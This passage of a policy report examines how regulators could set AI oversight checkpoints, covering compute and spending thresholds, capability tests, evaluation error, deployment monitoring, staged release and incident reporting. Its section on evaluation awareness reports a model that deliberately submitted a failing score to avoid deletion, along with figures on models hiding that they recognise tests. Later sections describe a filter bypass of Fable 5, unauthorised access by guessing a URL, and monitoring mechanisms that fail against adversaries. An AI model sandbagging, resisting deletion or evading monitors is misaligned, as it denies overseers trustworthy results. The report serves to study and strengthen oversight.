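Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose that the law cover large AI developers regardless of which models they build. Coverage might depend on a company's annual spending on AI research or compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, and compare the approach to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly.

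A trigger based on company size would have covered o1-mini, because OpenAI was a large developer. It would also have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, without anyone having to count the FLOP used to train it. A company can shrink a training run to stay below a compute threshold, but it cannot easily cut its whole research budget and remain at the frontier. Officials could also examine practices that aren't specific to one model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff.

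A spending threshold would miss small teams that do dangerous things cheaply. Someone who fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model to design pathogens may spend very little. Better training methods will also let more companies build capable models on modest budgets, so a spending threshold would become outdated for the same reason as a compute threshold. It could also cover a bank that spends heavily on AI but never trains a frontier model, unless the law defined the relevant spending narrowly. Developers could split their work among affiliates, so the law would have to combine spending across affiliates, as SB 53 does with revenue.

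A regulator of companies would still need to know which of a large developer's models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties would concern particular models, so the two approaches can work together. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, which leaves out any developer that falls below either one. A law that required meeting only one of them would miss fewer developers, but it would burden more companies that pose little risk. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other measures, such as the number of users, which would bring in widely used models after release.

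### Keeping the number up to date

A regulator that updates its threshold first has to decide what it should follow. If the aim is to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, the number has to fall as training methods improve. If the aim is to cover the most capable models of the day, it has to rise. Heim and Koessler add that it should rise if models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper compute brings in too many small developers. Starting from 10^26, the choice makes an enormous difference within two years:

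| What the threshold follows | Threshold after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed number) | 10^26 |
| A given ability, if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | 1.1×10^25 |
| A given ability, if the compute needed falls 60-fold a year | 2.8×10^22 |
| The largest training run, growing 4.6-fold a year | 2.1×10^27 |

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would be unworkable for all but the lightest duties, since Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above it by May 2025.

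Companies can plan around a fixed compute threshold, and legislators can slow the rate at which it becomes outdated by adding a minimum training cost. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. As compute became cheaper, $100 million would have bought more of it, so the amount of compute a model could use before being covered would have risen without an amendment. That would have relieved small developers but would not have addressed models that became dangerous with less compute.

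Letting officials set the threshold allows for judgement, but they may not use the power. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In California, a state department must recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

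A schedule would let regulators raise compute thresholds without making a new decision each time. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an online proposal, suggests that a regulator raise the maximum permitted size of training runs every January. Companies would submit their new models by the end of June, and those that passed evaluation could go on sale at the end of December. If none passed, the regulator would delay the next increase. Models no larger than those from two or three generations earlier would need no oversight.

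The last rule is risky because developers could use new methods to train models of an exempt size. Suppose the limit rises 4.6-fold a year and the regulator exempts each size after two years. An exempt training run could then produce a model a little weaker than the previous year's best models if methods improve threefold a year, or much stronger than them if methods improve sixtyfold a year.

Another option is to cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known training run. In mid-2025, when that run was Grok-3, the threshold would have been 4.6×10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models with numerical compute estimates on Epoch AI's list would have exceeded it. The workload would also stay manageable, since Epoch AI's main projection is that 11 notable models a year would meet this threshold by 2030, while more than 200 in total would exceed a fixed threshold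 of 10^26 FLOP.

However, one company's huge training run would raise the rolling threshold for everyone and release its rivals from duties, although their models would be no safer than before. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. It could address both problems by keeping a low fixed threshold for notification and using the rolling one only for more expensive duties. It would then learn the size of the largest run from the notifications, and would still be notified of models that fell below the rolling threshold.

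## Using capability tests to decide when a developer must stop

Once a filter such as training compute has picked out a model, someone has to decide whether it is dangerous enough to hold back. Many developers base this decision on a capability threshold, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as the level at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. The published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show how developers link a feared disaster to a test result.

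### From a disaster to a test score

The developer begins with a harm scenario, which is an account of how a model could contribute to a disaster. It then works out what the model would have to be able to do for the scenario to occur. It usually cannot test that ability directly, so it chooses a safer task as a proxy. Finally, it chooses the test score that will trigger an alarm, and sets it below the level it considers dangerous to leave a safety margin.

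Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the rare experts that a group lacks and needs to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed that model above CB-1 and below CB-2.

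Nobody can responsibly test for CB-2 by having a model design a real weapon. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use the model on substitute problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders then scored the teams' reports, partly on whether the plans were feasible.

Any of these steps can go wrong. A model might do well on bacteriophages because scientists have published so much about them, but worse on a virus that infects people. The scenario may also be mistaken. If would-be attackers lack laboratory skill more than expert knowledge, a model could cross CB-2 without making an attack much more likely. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to match the scenario more closely.

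OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, ties its two capability levels to different stages of development. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with a "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In hacking, "Critical" roughly means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

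Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". When it introduced them, it also promised "early warning evaluations" to flag models that were approaching a level (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the critical levels and adds "tracked capability levels" in some fields. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

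The right safety margin depends on how the test goes wrong. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an ability of 70 on some scale, and the test measures ability with a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model exactly at the danger level has an even chance of passing if the developer sets the alarm at 70, but only about a 2 percent chance if the alarm is set at 60.

A margin wide enough for random error may still be too narrow for a consistent bias. If the testers leave out useful tools and so underrate every model by 8 points, the same dangerous model scores 62 on average and fails to set off the alarm 34 percent of the time. They could compensate by lowering the alarm to 52, but if the bias did not exist, a safe model with an ability of 55 would set off the alarm 73 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. Better knowledge of the test's bias would let the developer use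 a narrower margin and stop fewer safe models.

An alarming test result also has to lead to action. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026, and issued three more versions by the end of May. Revising a policy this often lets a company apply what it learns, but it also lets the company move a threshold just as a model is about to reach it. A regulator that relied on company thresholds would need to know which version applied when testing began.

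### What a second test is worth

Suppose developers produce 20 frontier models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average, the test misses 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 dangerous models a year, or one every two and a half years, and stops 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 safe ones a year. Slightly more than half of all alarms are false.

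A regulator could add a second test with the same error rates and let either test stop a model. If the tests' errors are independent, both miss a dangerous model 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, so misses fall to 0.08 a year. A safe model passes both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so false alarms rise to 18 × 0.19 = 3.4 a year.

The benefit depends on that independence, which is hard to achieve. Two teams may use the same restricted connection to the model, the same software tools and the same published prompting methods. If those methods fail to bring out an ability, both teams will miss it. Suppose a shared weakness of this kind makes both tests miss 10 percent of dangerous models, and each test still misses 20 percent in total. Each test must then miss about 11 percent of the remaining dangerous models, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.2. If those remaining misses are independent,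 both tests miss a dangerous model with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 11 percent, which is nearly three times the 4 percent for fully independent tests.

| Testing arrangement | Dangerous models missed per year | Safe models stopped per year | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Two independent tests, either can stop a model | 0.08 | 3.4 | 0.5% |
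| The same, but half of each test's misses have a shared cause | 0.22 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| The same, but all misses have a shared cause | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.7% |
| Two independent tests, both must raise the alarm | 0.72 | 0.2 | 3.9% |

If the two tests err independently, adding the second prevents 0.32 misses a year but causes 1.6 more false alarms. Leaving aside the cost of the test, it is worth adding if missing a dangerous model does at least five times as much harm as stopping a safe one. If half of the misses have a shared cause, missing a dangerous model must do at least nine times as much harm. If all of them do, the second test only stops more safe models.

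The last column matters when the possible harm is very large. If a dangerous model would do a hundred times as much harm as a delay, and the delay would prevent that harm, it makes sense to hold back any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. After a model passes one of these tests, that chance is still above 1 percent. Passing two independent tests brings it below 1 percent, but passing two tests with a common weakness may not.

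A regulator would gain more from a second team that worked differently than from one that repeated the first team's work. The second team might receive a version of the model without safeguards, train it further on the dangerous task, or recruit specialists the first team lacked. The regulator could also reduce false alarms by requiring a closer examination after the first alarm, before anyone stops the model.

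### Tests that miss part of a model's ability

Testers often have too little time, access or material to find a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper bound. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

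If a model can solve every task in a test, the test can't show that the model is below a threshold. It shows only that the model is at least that capable. To clear the model, testers need tasks that a dangerous model would pass and this one fails, and good reason to think it failed because it lacks the ability.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 shows how limited an outside test can be. METR (2026) tested an early version through Anthropic's programming interface, questioned the company, and recorded its conclusions on 23 September. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic released the model 47 days after METR recorded its conclusions. A developer can keep training a model or improving its tools during such a gap, so a regulator should ask what has changed since the test. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary,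 although METR approved the final text. METR later used much more internal information for a broader assessment of AI research at the company.

Faulty tools can hide ability as well. Teams in Anthropic's biology exercise reported significant practical problems, which the company traced partly to the software around Mythos 5.2 and not necessarily to the model itself. A group with better software might have got more out of the same model. This kind of error could be large, judging by Heim and Koessler's figures for how much improvements after pre-training can add to a model's ability.

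### When a model recognises the test

A model can also score badly because it does not try. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes an extreme case in which a model worked out all the correct answers internally, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. More effort by the testers would not necessarily have corrected that score, because the model already had the answers.

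A model can deliberately score low on a test only if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. IAPS cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 80 percent of evaluations as tests, compared with 72 percent for the model before it. It revealed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent for the earlier model. Testers who relied on the model to say when it recognised a test would have missed most cases.

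The figure for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 was higher still. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that in one of the institute's tests the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks rules when it has the chance. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model nearly always considers that it might be being tested.

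The 96 percent figure is less useful to a regulator for judging capability tests, because a model that recognises a hacking test may still solve every problem it can. Recognising the test makes a capability score too low only if it also makes the model try less hard. Testers could check for this by giving the model the same problems with and without signs of a test, or by training it further with rewards for correct answers and seeing whether its score jumps.

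Developers have published little about the size of this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested, using tools that read its internal activity, and a second model rated each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant the awareness was linked to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts and Opus 5.5 in 36 percent.

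As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator cannot use the 43 percent figure to set a larger safety margin. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as a limitation of its misalignment assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

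### High scores and real help

Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model may answer difficult questions about viruses correctly and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices in a laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

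Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, although chance could explain that difference too. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

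The trial is good evidence that beginners in mid-2025 could not turn a model's high scores into finished laboratory work. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people in the two groups completed the core tasks, too few to rule out even a doubling of the completion rate. Because the participants were beginners, the result is relevant to a threshold like CB-1 but provides almost no evidence about whether a model could replace a rare expert.

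A trial of this kind measures what a threshold is meant to capture, but it is slow. The laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. A regulator could not delay every new model that long, but it could commission occasional trials to find out what a given test score indicates in practice.

Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance lead testers to miss dangerous models. Testers also raise false alarms when a model scores well but gives people little real help. The same test might miss one dangerous model and raise a false alarm about another, so developers cannot assume that these errors cancel out.

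### A borderline call on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2. It released the model that month in two forms, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same model with stronger safeguards on biology and hacking. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results of the biology exercise, which point in both directions:

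| Closer to the threshold | Further from it |
|---|---|
| Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | No report, with this model or earlier ones, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| 13 of 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, and 14 of 16 on a problem about rare earths, thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without it | The model cited work of only superficial relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work |

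The outcome depends largely on the choice of measure. The model improved on Opus 5.5 by almost 80 percent when measured by working time saved, and a developer using this measure might have raised the alarm. However, its plans were still poor when judged on feasibility.

Feasibility seems the better guide to CB-2. Saving time for people who already know the field is different from replacing an expert a group lacks, and the highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The time estimates also depend on graders' opinions, and the participants were judging their own work. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable on this evidence, but someone who thought speed was the main obstacle to a novel weapon could reasonably have concluded the opposite.

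Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, and thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have made the decisive difference. But he objects that Anthropic did not make clear what higher score would have counted. Without a figure set in advance, a developer can decide that each small improvement is not enough, and never reach a point where it has to stop.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would warn of a sudden jump, because somebody may find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back. The feasibility score of 3 out of 10 reflects what particular teams managed in 16 hours. If other users later discovered that a second model could catch the first one's errors of judgment, the same weights might support much better plans, and Anthropic would have tested too early to see it. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might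 change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

A safety margin helps only if the developer tests a model whose score falls inside it. Suppose the danger level is a feasibility score of 7 and the alarm is set at 5. If scores went from 3 to 5 to 7 over three models, the alarm would warn the developer one model before the dangerous one. If they went from 3 to 8, the first model to trigger the alarm would already be dangerous. The developer could still prevent its release, but the weights would already exist and staff might be using them. This is a reason to test saved versions during training, and to have security ready for a stronger model than the developer expects.

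Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered its threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz disputes this decision, citing a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR tested the model and concluded, though with uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to automate such research fully. The two findings are compatible, since a tool can double a team's speed without replacing the team. If a threshold does not specify whether it concerns faster research or full automation, tests will not settle disputes over whether a model has crossed it.

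Developers also differ in what they do when they are unsure about a model's capabilities. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to issue a warning. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the previous night, based on tests from the preceding few days and expert opinion. Anthropic said in September that it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 and CB-2 "with some uncertainty", but it released the public version of that model with the same biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5.

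A regulator could state in advance how sure a developer must be that a model is safe. If releasing a dangerous model would do a hundred times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the developer should have to show that the chance the model is dangerous is below 1 percent, so a finding that it is "probably" safe would not be enough. The regulator could also require the developer to record, before testing starts, which results would require it to stop. The regulator might keep the exact test questions secret, as the US government does with its hacking benchmark.

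## Using deployment data to place checkpoints after training

A capability test measures what a model can do, but the harm a model causes also depends on who uses it, how often and with what permissions. Suppose a model makes a destructive mistake once in every 100,000 tasks. A small company that gives it 1,000 tasks a day would see one about every 100 days, and if the model can only write text, a person will probably catch the mistake. A large company that gives it a million tasks a day would see ten mistakes a day. If the model can also delete files or move money, some of these will do damage before anyone notices.

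The user's intentions matter too. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the same AI tools can defend computer systems or attack them. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters on hacking and biology. It also released the same model as Mythos 5, without the hacking filters, to a small group of cyberdefenders. A regulator that examined only the weights would have to treat the two products alike.

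### What a regulator could measure

| Measurement | Who holds the data | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and kind of users | The developer, and cloud companies that resell the model | Compare account lists with payment records and verify a sample of customers |
| Tools and permissions | The developer for its own staff, and customers for products they build | Inspect access settings and try actions the model should be unable to perform |
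| Length of unsupervised work | Whoever runs the model | Measure the time between human interventions in a random sample of logs |
| Inference compute | The developer, and the owner of the chips | Compare the developer's usage records with the owner's records of chip time |
| Share of the company's own research done by the model | The developer | Sample changes to code and training software, and interview staff |
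| Incidents | The developer, customers and victims | Compare the developer's reports with its logs and with complaints from outside |

The number of users is the easiest deployment data to collect, but it is a poor measure of danger. Inference compute is more informative because it can substitute for training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. However, total inference compute also rises when a harmless product becomes popular, so a regulator would need to know how much compute is used for each task.

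The share of research done by a model is the hardest to define. A model could write 90 percent of a company's code while people still made all the important decisions. A narrower measure is the share of changes to the training software that a human expert reviews. An inspector can check this by sampling. If a company says that experts review every change, but 5 percent go unreviewed, an inspector who picks 60 changes at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unreviewed change.

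The company under scrutiny holds the best data for most of these measurements. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same problem with psychological harm, where often only the platform suspected of causing it knows how long people use the product. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer has no data on that use either.

### What developers should disclose about internal use

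Outsiders know least about the models that developers use for their own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures for any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. It covers these models even if customers can also use them, whereas other definitions of internal deployment include only models that a company keeps to itself.

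| Category | What developers would disclose | Main risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of internal inference compute | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own research |
| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their work experts review | Rivals learn the company's methods, and risky practices attract scrutiny |
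| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards, attempts to defeat them, and results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers or a misaligned model learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how staff report problems, and planned responses to worrying behaviour | Weak procedures embarrass the company and give its rivals an excuse to do no better |

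Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence. They would start with four useful disclosures that take relatively little effort: the worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond to them, the differences in ability between its internal and public models, the safeguards it uses, and the share of changes to its training software that experts review.

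One proposal recommends that a company report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of its models changes significantly. Reports tied to product releases would miss research that never leads to a product. The proposal leaves "significant" undefined but discusses one promising definition: any change that invalidates the company's published argument that its internal use is safe. It would also require a report on any new privileged use, even if the company thought the old argument still covered it.

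Charnock and colleagues expect companies to have little incentive to mislead, because a written report could later count against them. This seems optimistic, since a false report is risky only if someone can compare it with the facts. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to internal models often cannot do this. They also warn that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely.

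Inspections would help with both problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR has since assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. These companies agreed to take part, but a regulator would need the power to inspect a company that refused.

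### Monitoring and controlling a running model

The company that runs a model can collect much of this data automatically. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, drawing mainly on academic research and product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

Ansari rated 15 of them as deployable now because at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. Providers count the tokens in each request for billing, including those a model uses to reason before answering. They identify account holders, keep logs, filter outputs, limit the number of requests, restrict which tools a model can use, and can suspend a customer's access. A regulator could therefore ask for usage records or cap a customer's usage without waiting for new technology.

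The other five would mostly give a regulator more detailed or more trustworthy information:

- **Two to three years away.** A sealed part of a chip could certify which model produced an answer. Cloud companies already sell such chips, but none of the four providers offers this certification through its model service. Providers could also log which parts of a model each request activates, which would help to show what kind of work it is doing.
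- **Five to ten years away.** A mathematical proof could show that a stated model produced an answer without revealing its weights. Researchers have done this for small models, but the computation is far too slow and expensive for frontier models. A certificate attached to every answer, linking it to the input and the model, also exists only in research.
- **Speculative.** No provider measures the energy used by each request, although data centres already have power meters.

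A "deployable" mechanism can still fail against someone determined to defeat it. Ansari considered 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as user or deployer. The ratings add up to 154 cases in which a mechanism could apply to an adversary, and Ansari judged the mechanism adequate in 38 of them, about a quarter. Ansari rated no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings involve judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

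The mechanisms that are ready now work best when the company running the model is honest, so a checkpoint that relies on usage records also needs inspectors, at least until chips can certify those records.

### Triggers based on the number of users

The EU's AI Act treats a model's number of users as one reason to regulate it. Under Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, officials presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The European Commission considers this and other factors, such as the number of registered end-users, when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold.

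A trigger based on user numbers takes effect only after a model has spread. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under these rules on 31 August 2026, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). By then, OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users for it, more than three and a half times the threshold (PPC Land, 2026). A service whose users double every six months would take about 11 months to grow from the threshold to that size.

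A lower threshold gives the regulator more warning. If the number of users doubles every six months and the regulator needs a year to examine a model, it should start the examination at a quarter of the number that worries it, or 2,500 business users instead of 10,000. This would work for harms that grow with the number of users, such as effects on education, but not for a model that is dangerous even with few users. An internal research model may have no registered business users, and a week before Anthropic released a similarly capable model to the public, it had offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 200 organisations.

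### Staged release and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can avoid some of this delay by releasing a model in stages. It offers the model to a small group, studies what happens, and then decides whether to admit more people. Each expansion is a checkpoint where the developer or a regulator can review what happened with the previous group. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way, although it designed the stages itself.

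The first stage was inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before staff used it widely. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and for more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They would use the model to find flaws in that software, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Before releasing models this capable to everyone, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, which it planned to refine on a less dangerous model first.

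A staged release limits harm only if the developer knows who is using the model. The unauthorised group that reached Mythos through a supplier got in on the first day by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the group still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks.

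The partners' work did provide useful evidence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May said they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that people could not verify and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. That rate is low partly because many of the reports were recent and repairs take time. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

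The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials objected to raising the total number of organisations with access to about 120, citing security and a shortage of compute. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, the company announced a larger expansion, adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release.

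One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months had passed since the company judged existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic may have finished strengthening the safeguards that week, but it had not published a standard that outsiders could use to check its claim. The release came 27 days before the 90-day report was due, although the May update had covered some of the same material.

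Anthropic had evidence that the safeguards worked. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filters across a wide range of requests, and had not found one. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The restricted stage gave Project Glasswing's members time to repair software and provided a measure of how good the model was at finding flaws. It could add little evidence about the safeguards, because the members were defenders with no reason to attack the filters.

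The size of a stage also limits which problems it can reveal. If one organisation in 1,000 would encounter a particular problem, a trial with 50 organisations has about a 5 percent chance of finding it, and a trial with 200 has an 18 percent chance. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take about 3,000 organisations. A small trial is therefore suited to finding common problems, and a developer needs to keep monitoring for rare ones after each expansion. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 by keeping all users' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

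Three days after the release, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a widely used product. In later tests, the company found that weaker models could produce the same results. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who must apply for the tier that suits their work.

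### How incidents can move the next checkpoint

The bypass of Fable 5 also led to earlier checks on later models. Anthropic promised that before it broadly released any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it would give the government expanded access to the model and its safeguards. A regulator could make this kind of change automatic. For example, if a model escaped from a test, the developer's next model would face a checkpoint during training instead of right before internal deployment.

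Such a rule needs a measure of severity, or every minor fault would lead to more regulation. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. Since a developer benefits from a low score, the regulator should have someone else do the scoring.

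Under-reporting is a bigger problem because it can put the stricter checkpoint on the wrong company. Suppose the rule applies to any developer that reports five or more serious incidents in a year. One developer has eight and reports six, so its next model faces an earlier checkpoint. Another has 20 but reports only four, so nothing changes for it. The rule punishes the more honest company and gives both a reason to report less. A company may also report few incidents because it has not looked for them. Anthropic, for example, found its three break-ins only when it reviewed its old test runs.

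A regulator can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two sources. Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents, customers and security researchers identify 10, and four appear in both sets. The developer has reported 40 percent of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it reports the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 12 / 0.4 = 30. The real number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear in both sources. Accidents that never leave the company may appear in neither, so inspectors would have to search the company's logs to find them.

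Penalties can also discourage concealment. If hiding an incident saves a developer $50 million in delays and the regulator discovers one hidden incident in five, the penalty has to exceed $250 million. If the regulator discovered half of all hidden incidents through better inspections, a penalty above $100 million would be enough.

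## Using trends to decide how often to check

A test result goes out of date as the developer trains the model further, gives it better tools and builds its successor. A regulator can use the pace of recent progress to decide how soon to test again.

### The longest safe gap between tests

Suppose a measured ability doubles every d months. The regulator picks a level it considers dangerous and sets the alarm at that level divided by m, so m is the safety margin expressed as a factor. Growing by a factor of m takes log2(m) doublings, or d × log2(m) months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm, crosses it the next day, and nobody finds out until the next test. Testing the model and putting safeguards in place then takes another L months. The gap between tests and the response must both fit into the time available, so

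longest gap = d × log2(m) − L

The table uses invented values, with a fourfold margin and a four-month response.

| Doubling time | Time from alarm to danger | Longest gap between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | None |

In the last row, even continuous testing would leave barely enough time to respond, so the regulator needs a faster response or a wider margin. Cutting the response time by a month adds a month to the gap between tests, while doubling the margin adds only d months, so widening the margin helps less when progress is fast. With a two-month doubling time, the regulator would need a 16-fold margin to test every four months, and the alarm would go off for many models that are far from dangerous.

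### METR's time horizons

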